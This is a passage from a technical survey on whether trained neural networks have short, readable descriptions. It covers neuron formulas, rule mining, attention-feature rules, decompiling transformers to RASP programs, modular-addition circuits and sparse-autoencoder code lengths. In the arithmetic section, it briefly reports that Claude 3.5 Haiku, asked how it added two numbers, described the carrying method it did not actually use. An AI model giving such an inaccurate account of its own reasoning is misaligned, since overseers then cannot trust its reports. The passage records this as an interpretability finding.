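Output layers don't always have compact rules either. In one digit network, the researchers trained the first three layers to reconstruct the images, then trained an output layer to identify the digits. They found no accurate rule of any length for the output neurons. Perhaps training a whole network to identify digits concentrates the evidence for each digit in a few neurons, while training it to reconstruct images doesn't.

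### Formulas built from human concepts

A rule such as "at least 4 of these 8 neurons" is only useful to a reader who knows what the eight neurons respond to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) built rules from concepts that people already have. They used photographs in which every pixel had labels from a list of 1,105 concepts, such as *water*, *bed* and *blue*. For each of 512 neurons near the end of an image network, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then searched for the formula with AND, OR and NOT that best matched those places. The search started from single concepts, then repeatedly extended the ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten best results, up to a maximum length.

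Each formula was scored by its intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron, which is the area both cover divided by the total area that either covers. A perfect match scores 1. The best single concept for one neuron was *bullring*, with an IoU of 0.05. The score rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. A person would say "sports fields, except for football" where the ten-concept formula lists bullrings, baseball fields, tennis courts and so on, and excludes football fields and railings.

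On average, the IoU rose from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for ten, and improved little after that. If the neuron and the formula cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.099 means that only about 18% of each area overlaps with the other. Part of this mismatch comes from the method, since the neurons' activation maps are much coarser than the photographs.

A better search improves the formulas very little. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula up to a chosen length. The usual search missed it for 9% to 39% of neurons, depending on the network. But for the neurons where the two searches disagreed, average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 in one network, and by less in the other two.

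La Rosa and Gilpin also found formulas of equal length and fit that mean different things. One neuron matched "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room" exactly as well as "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The photographs included no ball pits in dining rooms, so we can't tell from them whether the neuron would respond to one, and we can't use length or accuracy to choose between the two rules.

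The list of concepts is a more serious limitation. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best short formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape", and saw from the pictures that activate it that it responds to vertical rails. The data set had no label for vertical rails, so the formula has to list things that have them, much as a formula that can only name objects has to list cats and cars for the neuron in InceptionV1. Such a formula cannot be exact, because any formula treats two pixels with the same labels alike.

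Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. In about a third of the meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, as with the vertical rails. So the researchers could often see a common property that was missing from the formula.

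Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The formulas described which words and parts of speech occur in each sentence, and the fit was still improving at more than 30 terms. One neuron was mostly active when the second sentence contained "nobody", with an IoU of 0.465. Another scored higher, at 0.586, with the rule that the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Anyone can apply that rule, but they labelled the neuron "unclear". Since nearly every sentence contains a noun, the rule probably scores well because it is usually true and the neuron is usually active.

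The sentence neurons with the best-fitting formulas tended to be active when the network was wrong (*r* = −0.60), while for the image neurons, a better fit was weakly associated with the network being right (*r* = 0.31). Mu and Andreas explain that judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting words, so a neuron that a simple rule about words describes well is probably a shortcut that a good reader wouldn't use.

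All these formulas describe only a neuron's strongest responses, or whether it is active at all. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the top 0.5% of activations is a small part of what an image neuron does. They searched for separate formulas for several ranges of activation, which gives a fuller but longer description of the neuron.

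### Letting the code length choose the rules

Researchers in the studies so far chose the penalty or the maximum length by hand. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, instead used the MDL principle, under which a rule must save more bits than it takes to write down. Their rules connect neurons in one layer with neurons in the next, or with the network's answers. A typical rule is that when at least *l* neurons in one group are active, at least *k* neurons in another group usually are too.

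Suppose a neuron is active on 500 of 10,000 images. Specifying which 500 takes about 2,860 bits. Another neuron is active on 600 images, including 450 of those 500. If the receiver already knows the 600, picking out the 450 takes about 480 bits and specifying the remaining 50 takes about 450, for a total of about 930. A rule connecting the two neurons takes only a few dozen bits to state, so including it makes the whole description shorter.

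For ordinary image networks, this method returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules for a pair of layers, while older pattern-mining methods tend to return millions. One rule connects seven breeds of dog, including the pug and the Pekinese, with five neurons. Pictures generated to activate all five neurons together show the flat face that these breeds share, while pictures for the single neurons show little that a person can recognise. To check that the rules matter, Fischer and colleagues cut the connections to a class from the neurons in its rules. The network's accuracy on that class fell, often to zero, and the drop was much larger than after random cuts.

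The dog rule is short, but it only becomes readable once someone looks at the generated pictures and labels them "flat-faced dogs". Like the attribute counts of Shi and colleagues, the code leaves out the information needed to explain the things it refers to. A reader who wants to understand the whole layer also has to go through up to 3,000 of these short rules.

### Rules for attention features

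Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules for a language model's features from its weights. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. At position *t*, a head compares the current activations *x*ₜ with the activations *x*ᵢ at each position up to *t*. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted sum:

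*y*ₜ = Σᵢ *a*(*t*,*i*) W_V *x*ᵢ

*a*(*t*,*i*) = exp *s*(*t*,*i*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*t*,*j*)

*s*(*t*,*i*) = (W_Q *x*ₜ) · (W_K *x*ᵢ)

The matrices W_V, W_Q and W_K are learned in training. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head attends to, and W_V determines what it copies from them.

A sparse autoencoder replaces each *x*ᵢ by a sum of dictionary directions *d*ₖ, each multiplied by its feature's activation *f*ₖ(*x*ᵢ). A second autoencoder, trained on the head's outputs, supplies the output features that need explaining. An output feature with direction *u* is active when *y*ₜ · *u* is positive. Putting the sum for *x*ᵢ into the equations gives

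*y*ₜ · *u* = Σᵢ *a*(*t*,*i*) Σₖ *f*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) V(*k*)

*s*(*t*,*i*) = Σ_q Σₖ *f*_q(*x*ₜ) *f*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) A(*q*,*k*)

where V(*k*) = (W_V *d*ₖ) · *u* and A(*q*,*k*) = (W_Q *d*_q) · (W_K *d*ₖ). The value score V(*k*) measures how strongly feature *k*, at the place the head looks at, promotes the output feature. The attention score A(*q*,*k*) measures how strongly feature *q*, at the current position, draws the head's attention to feature *k*. In this role, *q* is a query feature and *k* a key feature. Apart from the autoencoder's rebuilding error, nothing is lost in this rewriting, and both scores can be calculated from the weights without running any text.

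If both scores are positive, the pair gives a skip-gram rule in which the output feature is active when *k* occurs somewhere earlier and *q* is active now. For example, Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that is active on "then" when "If" came earlier, whatever is in between.

An absence rule describes an exception. If another key feature draws more attention than *k* but has a negative value score, it takes attention away from *k*, because the attention weights add up to 1, and suppresses the output feature. For example, one feature is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is only slightly negative (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

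When promoting and suppressing features compete, the result can be a counting rule. Suppose *n* earlier positions contain a key feature with a value score of 1, *m* positions contain one with a score of −1, and all of them attract equal attention. If the head ignores everything else, the sum comes to

(*n* − *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

and the output feature is active exactly when *n* is greater than *m*. In practice, the researchers found only a few examples of counting, such as a feature that tends to be more active the more often "games" has appeared.

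The researchers tested the skip-gram rules on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, using 100 random output features per head. The dictionary of input features has 24,576 entries, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, they took the 100 keys with the highest value scores and the 100 best queries for each key. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by how much each pair affected the output feature on sample text. They joined the top pairs with OR to form the feature's rule, then tested it on the texts where the feature was most active and on random texts where it was inactive.

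About 100 skip-gram rules could describe most features well. Ranking pairs by their effect on sample text found more of the active examples with fewer pairs, but also produced more false alarms. In higher layers, the rules fit less well and the lists had to be longer.

The test was fairly easy because random texts rarely come close to matching a feature's pattern, so a rule that is much too broad can still score well. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, which also makes explanations based on a feature's top examples misleading.

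Absence rules seem to be common, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took only the strongest key-query pair and checked whether the dictionary contained any distractor, meaning a key feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. They report distractors for a majority of features overall, but give two figures for the first layer, over a quarter of features in one place and over a third in another. The appendix breaks the share down by layer and shows that it grows in higher layers.

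This figure counts features that something could suppress, and with 24,576 candidates, some distractors should turn up by chance. Only 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. But when the researchers inserted distractor words into texts that activated first-layer features, the activations fell, and fell further with each extra copy. So a complete description of these features has to include the exceptions, which makes it longer than the list of skip-grams.

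### Is a list of 100 patterns a rule?

Even one skip-gram covers more texts than anyone could write down, because it ignores the words in between, so a list of 100 skip-grams isn't a lookup table of texts. The list is also easy to apply, because the patterns don't interact and a reader can check them one at a time. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, each extra line in a set of rules slowed people by only about a second, although the longest sets had ten lines.

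A list of 100 word pairs can be a lookup table, but the number of pairs doesn't show whether it is. One first-layer feature responds in various car-related contexts. Its highest-scoring keys are "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its queries include "sober", "cruise" and "seat". If a list of 100 pairs consists of every combination of ten such keys with ten such queries, naming the twenty features takes about 250 bits, whereas naming 100 pairs with nothing in common takes about 2,400 bits.

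A reader can shorten the first list further, to something like "a word for a vehicle, then a word about driving", and use that to guess which other pairs belong. Memorising all 100 pairs in the second list doesn't help a reader guess the next one. Both lists have 100 entries, so to tell them apart we would have to compare their lengths after compression. Friedman and colleagues didn't do this, so we don't know how many of their lists reduce to short rules.

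The entries also get harder to read in higher layers. In the first layer, a reader can identify each input feature by the words that activate it. Further up, the features in a rule need descriptions of their own. If a second-layer feature needs 100 pairs and each of the 200 features in those pairs needs another 100, the full description has 20,000 pairs of words, unless the features share parts. Descriptions grew the same way in the older rule-extraction methods.

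On a single text, only a few feature pairs usually matter. In a 2025 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Kamath and colleagues used similar pairs to explain which tokens an attention head attends to in one prompt. Such an explanation can be much shorter than a list that covers every text, but it doesn't show what the feature will do on other texts.

### What a poor fit can mean

Short rules may fit a feature badly because the feature is holistic, because the dictionary supplied a bad feature, or because the rule language lacks the terms needed to describe it. The curves can look the same in all three cases.

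One can test the rule language by adding to it while keeping the feature fixed. Adding "vertical rails" would shorten one of Mu and Andreas's formulas to a single term, and allowing AND to combine with "at least M of N" would make the rule in the example of the strong and weak inputs exact. If the curve improves sharply after such a change, the earlier curve reflected the limits of the language. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the vocabulary people use to describe it.

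Dictionaries are harder to judge. Friedman and colleagues suspect that their dictionary partly causes the poor fit in higher layers. The LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* reports similar problems with another model. Its features often mixed several meanings, and many labels were poor, such as "product descriptions" for features that kept appearing in unrelated text. If a rule relates two badly labelled features, readers may learn nothing from it even when it is correct.

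In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for the simplest features, those tied to one group of related words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into predictions, then checked whether the ten highest-scoring words were similar. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle.

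In Llama 3.1 8B, features that recognise particular input words were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the layers. Features that promote particular output words became steadily more common, making up over half of the features in the last layer. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng based on one layer of each model, but the pattern across layers changed little when they moved the cutoffs. Removing features that met the cutoffs changed the model's score for the predicted word far more than removing similar features that did not.

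The features that failed aren't necessarily holistic. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can help determine what the next attention layer attends to without representing any recognisable word. Such a feature may have a precise and even simple function that a rule about words would miss.

One could test a dictionary by keeping the rule language fixed and changing the features, for example to the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues found to be equally sparse. Friedman and colleagues suggest training the dictionary to favour features with short rules. That might well produce readable features, but the training would build in the link between length and readability, so the result could no longer be evidence for that link.

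To show that a feature is holistic, it isn't enough that every rule fails. Something based on likeness has to succeed. The simplest holistic feature would be active whenever the input is close enough to a template. In a language with distances, its description is the template plus a radius. In a language of yes-or-no conditions it can be extremely long, and a result by Zhang and colleagues indicates how long. They consider rules that join *m* simple features with AND, where each feature cuts the space of activations in two along a flat boundary. For a smooth, rounded region in *r* dimensions, they show that the best such rule has an error of at most a constant times

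*m*^(−2/(*r*−1))

Halving this bound takes twice as many features in three dimensions, about 23 times as many in ten, and about 800 trillion times as many in 100. The calculation assumes that the data spread smoothly in all directions. Real activations probably vary in fewer directions, so the true curve should fall faster. But a feature based on likeness to a template would still give the same slow, endless improvement we would expect from a feature with no short description.

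To tell them apart, researchers can give the same feature to two predictors, one that uses rules and one that compares each input with a few stored examples, and count the bits each needs. If the example-based predictor needs clearly fewer bits, the feature is holistic in the psychologists' sense. None of the studies above made this comparison, so their curves show which features have short rules in a given language, but not which of the others people would recognise as wholes.

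## When can a trained network be rewritten as a short program?

Rules for single features get long when they refer to other features that need rules of their own. A program can avoid some of this growth by computing an intermediate result once and reusing it, and by using the same few lines to handle inputs of any length. Researchers have turned some small networks, each trained on a single task, into programs a few lines long. A 2023 conjecture predicts which tasks allow this, based on the length of a program in a language designed for transformers.

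### A programming language for transformers

Python is a poor language for describing a transformer because a Python program can loop over its input as often as necessary, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers and handles all positions in parallel. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations match those of a transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) explains that a RASP program has no loops or branches, and that it takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. Some operations change the entry at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The others work like an attention head, comparing positions using a test, such as whether two symbols are the same, and averaging the values at the positions that pass.

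A transformer can easily represent a short RASP program, but training might not find it. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that training usually does. They restricted RASP further, to a version called RASP-L, and predicted that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to give right answers on longer ones if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must be a simple RASP-L program, and the training data must rule out any shorter program that fails on other inputs. They suggested a possible explanation based on a version of the MDL principle, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

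Their simplest example is counting. Given 2 and 5, the network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A program can do this by writing the first number, then repeatedly adding one and writing the result until it reaches the second number. None of these steps depends on how far apart the two numbers are. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100.

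Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on other tasks, which they sorted by whether they could write a simple RASP-L program for each. Networks generalised to longer inputs on the tasks with programs but not on the others. This test's weakness is that a task counts as hard when nobody has found a short program for it. In a more convincing second test, the researchers changed the format of hard tasks, including parity and addition, to make a simple program possible, for example by letting the network write down intermediate steps. Networks trained on the new versions generalised.

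RASP-L is also RASP restricted to operations that transformers seem able to learn, so choosing this language assumes part of the prediction, much like leaving "or else" out of Feldman's formulas. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short RASP program for a task may not make the task easy to learn, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically.

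*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner is given the correct outputs for inputs up to half its maximum length, and it picks a transformer that reproduces them and is close to the simplest available. If one idealised transformer, with limits on how it uses positions, can solve the task at every length, the learner eventually handles full-length inputs correctly too. To show which tasks qualify, the paper uses C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts.

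The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP as a whole, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function, so no computable formula can give it.

For two restricted versions of C-RASP, there is a formula, and it depends on program length. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, show that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest program. Suppose the inputs are strings of *a*s and *b*s. "More than *k* *a*s" takes a single comparison, and writing down *k* takes about log₂ *k* bits. "An even number of *a*s, but no more than 2*k*" takes *k* + 1 comparisons, because the language has no operation for remainders:

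#*a* = 0 or #*a* = 2 or … or #*a* = 2*k*

When *k* is 1,000, counting takes one comparison with a ten-bit number, while parity takes 1,001 comparisons. The upper limit on the number of examples needed therefore grows like a power of *k* for counting but exponentially in *k* for parity. In experiments, counting generalised almost perfectly, while parity failed even when the strings contained at most about 50 *a*s. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples. But it gives a reason, based on description length in a fixed language, for a difference that the image generators of Wang and colleagues also showed.

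### From weights to a program

Zhou and colleagues made no claim about what happens inside the network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small trained transformers, meaning they recovered a program from the weights.

The researchers first translate the network exactly into D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP. Each program starts with two variables, `token` for the symbol at each position and `pos` for the position itself. `select` gives each pair of positions a score, and `aggregate` turns the scores into attention weights and uses them to take a weighted average of a variable. `element_wise_op` performs the computation of an MLP layer, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

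A transformer adds information from different sources into the same activations. The translation separates it again by giving every route through the network its own variable. Layer normalisation doesn't fit this scheme, because it divides the activations at each position by their spread, which differs from input to input. The researchers replace the spread with a constant, and the translation is exact only if that makes no difference to the network's behaviour.

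The resulting program can be very long, with 16,201,616 lines for a network with four layers and four heads per layer. In each layer, every head adds its own copy of every variable and the MLP then doubles the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the last layer compares 2,000 variables with one another, which takes four million lines, so the four heads take 16 million.

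The next step is causal pruning, a form of ablation. The researchers put an adjustable gate on each connection, and closing the gate replaces whatever passed through it with a constant. They then train the gates to keep the output close to the original network's while leaving as few open as possible. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and layers, then split up only those that remain.

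Finally, they try to replace each remaining operation with a primitive, a ready-made operation from a library, such as "the two symbols are the same", "one position back" or "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive works, they simplify the numbers as far as they can and inspect the result by eye.

Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and the researchers compare them with the programs on inputs of up to 150. They call a decompilation successful if any program reaches 90%, and they keep the shortest program that does.

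For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 16,201,616 lines came down to three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The first line has no selector, so the head attends equally to every position, and `a1` contains the share of each character. For the string *babcb*, ignoring the markers around it, the shares are 3/5 for *b* and 1/5 each for *a* and *c*. The second line uses each share as the score for the same character, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, with *b* getting the highest. A single-layer network, whose full translation had only 56 lines, reduced to an equivalent program.

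Copying a string in which no symbol repeats takes two look-ups. The first records the symbol that comes just before each position. The second finds the position that follows the symbol just written and copies the symbol there. For example, when a network copying 14, 23, 6, 9 has just written 23, it finds the position preceded by 23 and writes 6. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would match. "Copy the string" is shorter in English than "copy the string, which has no repeats", but only the longer description corresponds to this short program. Networks trained to copy random strings made up of just two different symbols didn't generalise to longer strings.

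The number of lines can be a misleading measure of length, because one line can contain a large table of numbers. Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations in the final programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. In the program for sorting, the first line contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or 22,500 entries. Its entries are largest where one number is slightly larger than the other, so a reader can summarize a heat map of the matrix as "the next larger number". The program would have the same number of lines if the entries were random, but no reader could summarize them.

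### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues tested networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as the rule that brackets must be correctly nested. For each language, the network had to predict at each step which symbols could come next.

| | Tasks | Networks that generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled, among those that generalised | Decompiled, among the rest |
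|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

These figures describe one network per task. The researchers trained networks with many different settings and picked the one that did best on long inputs, so the table doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would succeed.

For the eight algorithmic tasks on which a network had generalised, the researchers trained ten networks each from different random starting points, keeping the other settings fixed. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled. The link between generalising and having a short program is strong, but it has exceptions in both directions. When the task was to find the majority symbol in each of three interleaved strings, none of the ten networks generalised with the chosen settings, but two could be decompiled. On a copying task, all ten generalised,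 but only seven could be decompiled.

Part of the link may come from how Huang and colleagues measure a match. The program has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its right answers, so a network that makes erratic mistakes on long inputs is hard to imitate even if it follows a simple rule on short ones. The researchers tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor at longer ones. When they required a match only on short inputs, they could decompile three of the six. With the other three, holding the layer-normalisation scale constant still made nearly every answer wrong.

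### What a failed decompilation means

Five networks made no errors on the formal-language tests at any length up to 150, yet the method failed on them. In each case, fixing the scale in layer normalisation changed the network's behaviour too much. All five languages have short descriptions in English:

| Language | Which strings belong |
|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | no three 0s in a row |
| D₃ | brackets nested at most three deep |
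| (aaaa)\* | only *a*s, in a multiple of four |
| (abab)\* | *abab*, repeated any number of times |
| {0,1,2}\*02\* | the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 |

D₃ shows most clearly that a failure doesn't mean the task has no short program. Huang and colleagues decompiled the networks for brackets nested at most 2, 4 and 12 deep. The program for a depth of 4 has four lines. It computes the share of opening brackets, of closing brackets and of the marker that starts the string. Since the marker occurs exactly once, the program can use its share as the unit for counting brackets. Another opening bracket is allowed as long as

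share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of the start marker

Replacing 4 with 3 gives a program for D₃. So the task has a short solution in D-RASP, but the network may have learned a different one that relies on the varying scale.

There is also a D-RASP program of about five lines for strings without three 0s in a row. The next symbol may be a 0 unless the last two symbols were both 0, so the program only has to fetch the previous symbol and compare it with the current one.

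The theory predicts that the network will fail on the last language in the table, because no C-RASP program can express it. The network did well anyway, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is because they hadn't designed especially hard test strings. It may have learned an approximation that would fail on harder ones.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, failing to find a short program for a network is only weak evidence that none exists. To rule one out, researchers would need a separate argument, such as a proof that the programming language cannot express what the network does.

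### Modular addition and the missing operation

Some networks can be rewritten as short programs only after someone adds the right operation to the language. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published the best-known example, a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. In Python, the task is `(a + b) % 113`. Storing the answers for all 12,769 pairs in a table would take about 87,000 bits.

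The network doesn't add the numbers and subtract 113. Its method resembles a clock, on which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the hand starts again after a full circle. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. To add two angles, it uses the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

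and the matching one for sines. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. Wrong answers give smaller cosines, but with a single frequency the closest one would still score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer with a cosine near 1 at one frequency usually has a clearly smaller cosine at another.

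The formula takes one line in a language with cosines, plus about 22 bits to choose five of the 56 possible frequencies. The same network would look much like a lookup table in a language of yes-or-no conditions on the two numbers. Someone trying to replace its operations with primitives from a library without cosines would have had to report failure.

The network's method is also longer than the shortest solution and harder to recognise. Few people who saw the sum of cosines without an explanation would realise that it performs modular addition. In 2023, another group found that networks with a slightly different architecture learn a different method for the same task. The group called this method "pizza" to distinguish it from the clock. Researchers later used these small networks as test cases for proofs about what a model computes.

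### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their method looks messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues reported that several models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solve arithmetic problems with many narrow heuristics. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to other ranges, or to numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer tends to get the highest total because it fits the most patterns.

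*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 forum post, generalises this to neural networks as a whole. Its author suggests that researchers might be able to explain each pass through a network with between a thousand and a million heuristics, each simple enough to understand. The author says the idea's main weakness is that any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited.

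Description length makes this objection more precise. If each of a thousand heuristics takes 50 bits, the full list takes 50,000 bits, even though each heuristic is easy to read. A reader who understood every heuristic would still have to add up hundreds of small contributions to predict the model's answer. In principle, a person could use the list to simulate the whole network, but not in a reasonable time.

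In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, with one part that grows with the number and others that repeat with periods such as 10 and 100. The models appear to add by rotation, much like the modular addition network. That same year, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one.

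A neuron that is active for a range of answers, or for answers with a certain last digit, could be responding to one part of such a helix. In that case, a language with rotations would describe the neuron in far fewer terms than a list of ranges. But both 2025 studies looked mainly at two-digit additions, so they don't show that a short program describes all of a model's arithmetic.

### Networks built to be discrete

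Researchers can build a network that is easy to decompile instead of decompiling an ordinary one. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this with the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code*. It has a growing list of separate numbers instead of mixed activations. Each attention head fetches one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. These choices start soft and become all-or-nothing by the end of training.

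To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head reads from a fixed number of places back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They then search for a formula for each MLP. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20. Programs from an earlier method for recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one item at a time, were perfectly accurate on 21. Zhang and colleagues also extracted accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, which the earlier method can't handle. Their least accurate program, for a physics task about magnetism, was 2% accurate. They had left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, so these results are weak evidence of how many tasks have short programs.

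Even a short and exact formula can take some work to read. For one task, the extracted code simplifies to

*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂

where both inputs are 0 or 1. Trying all four combinations shows that this is the exclusive or. The raw code had the same content, but with constants such as 0.41 and 3.57, which would have made it much harder to recognise.

One task can also have several short programs. The network normally used an MLP to find the larger of two neighbouring numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned to fetch the larger number with an attention head. The task's shortest solution was the same both times, so no one could have used its length to tell which program to look for. The architecture forces each step to be simple, so success with these networks doesn't show that ordinary transformers contain programs of this kind.

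### Programs written directly into weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small neural networks without training them. One network, with 20,486 weights, played a simplified version of the video game Breakout. That month, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the experiment and then decompiled the networks, as they describe in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

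Two language models, Astra itself and Claude Opus 5.5, were given one of Astra's Breakout networks and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights but were not allowed to run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both models, the network ignores the bricks, uses two neurons to track the ball's direction and four to predict where it will land, and moves the paddle there.

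This is a much closer match than the 90% that Huang and colleagues required, but the case was much easier. Astra apparently planned a strategy first and then translated it into weights, so there was a program to recover. Only about 4% of the network's weights are non-zero, and many of those are so large that the neurons act as switches. At ten bits per weight, writing down the whole network takes about 205,000 bits, while listing only the non-zero weights and their positions takes about 13,000. By contrast, nearly all the weights of a network trained on the game are non-zero, and they are mostly small.

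The two models also decompiled written networks that played badly, scoring 14 points and 1 point compared with about 500 for Astra's. The resulting programs matched every move, including the mistakes, so these networks were readable because of how they were made rather than how well they played.

Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and combined them into patterns for each digit.

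| How the classifier was made | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

The method in the middle row is holistic recognition with ten templates. The procedure is short, but the templates contain 7,840 pixel values, or about 63,000 bits at eight bits each. Someone who has never seen the digits can't work out those values from a rule. Astra had to write its networks without access to the images, so its low score partly reflects missing data. A program written with access to them might do much better, but the experiment doesn't show how long that program would have to be.

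Goworek and colleagues asked language models to describe some trained networks from their weights, but didn't decompile any. For three new games, Astra could usually tell where things were on the board but missed most of how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it mistook the action that hits a mole for one the player avoids. The perfect match on Breakout was for a network that started out as a program, so it doesn't show how many trained networks could be decompiled in the same way.

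## Does compressing activations or weights give parts that people can read?

Researchers who decompile a small network already know its task, which helps them guess what program to look for. Nobody has a list of the tasks a language model performs, so some researchers use a training procedure to choose the parts. The procedure searches for a short description of the network's activations or weights, and the researchers then check whether people can read the parts.

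### A sparse autoencoder as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, asked how many bits a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs to describe a network's activations. They imagine sending the activations to a friend. The sender transmits the SAE's dictionary once. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the sender then lists which entries are active and how strongly, and the friend adds up the matching directions. With L₀ active entries out of *D*, and *B* bits for each strength, a token takes at most about

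L₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits. Naming one entry out of 16,384 takes 14 bits. If each strength takes 8 bits, then 64 active entries take 64 × 22 = 1,408 bits.

Someone who only wants a low L₀ can keep enlarging the dictionary until one entry is enough for every activation. The formula discourages this, because a larger dictionary makes each entry longer to name. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes for one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits per strength:

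| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last code, but that figure comes from multiplying 7 by log₂ *D* where the formula adds them. The SAE still has the shortest code, though its lead over a giant lookup table is much smaller than the paper suggests. The SAE also captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

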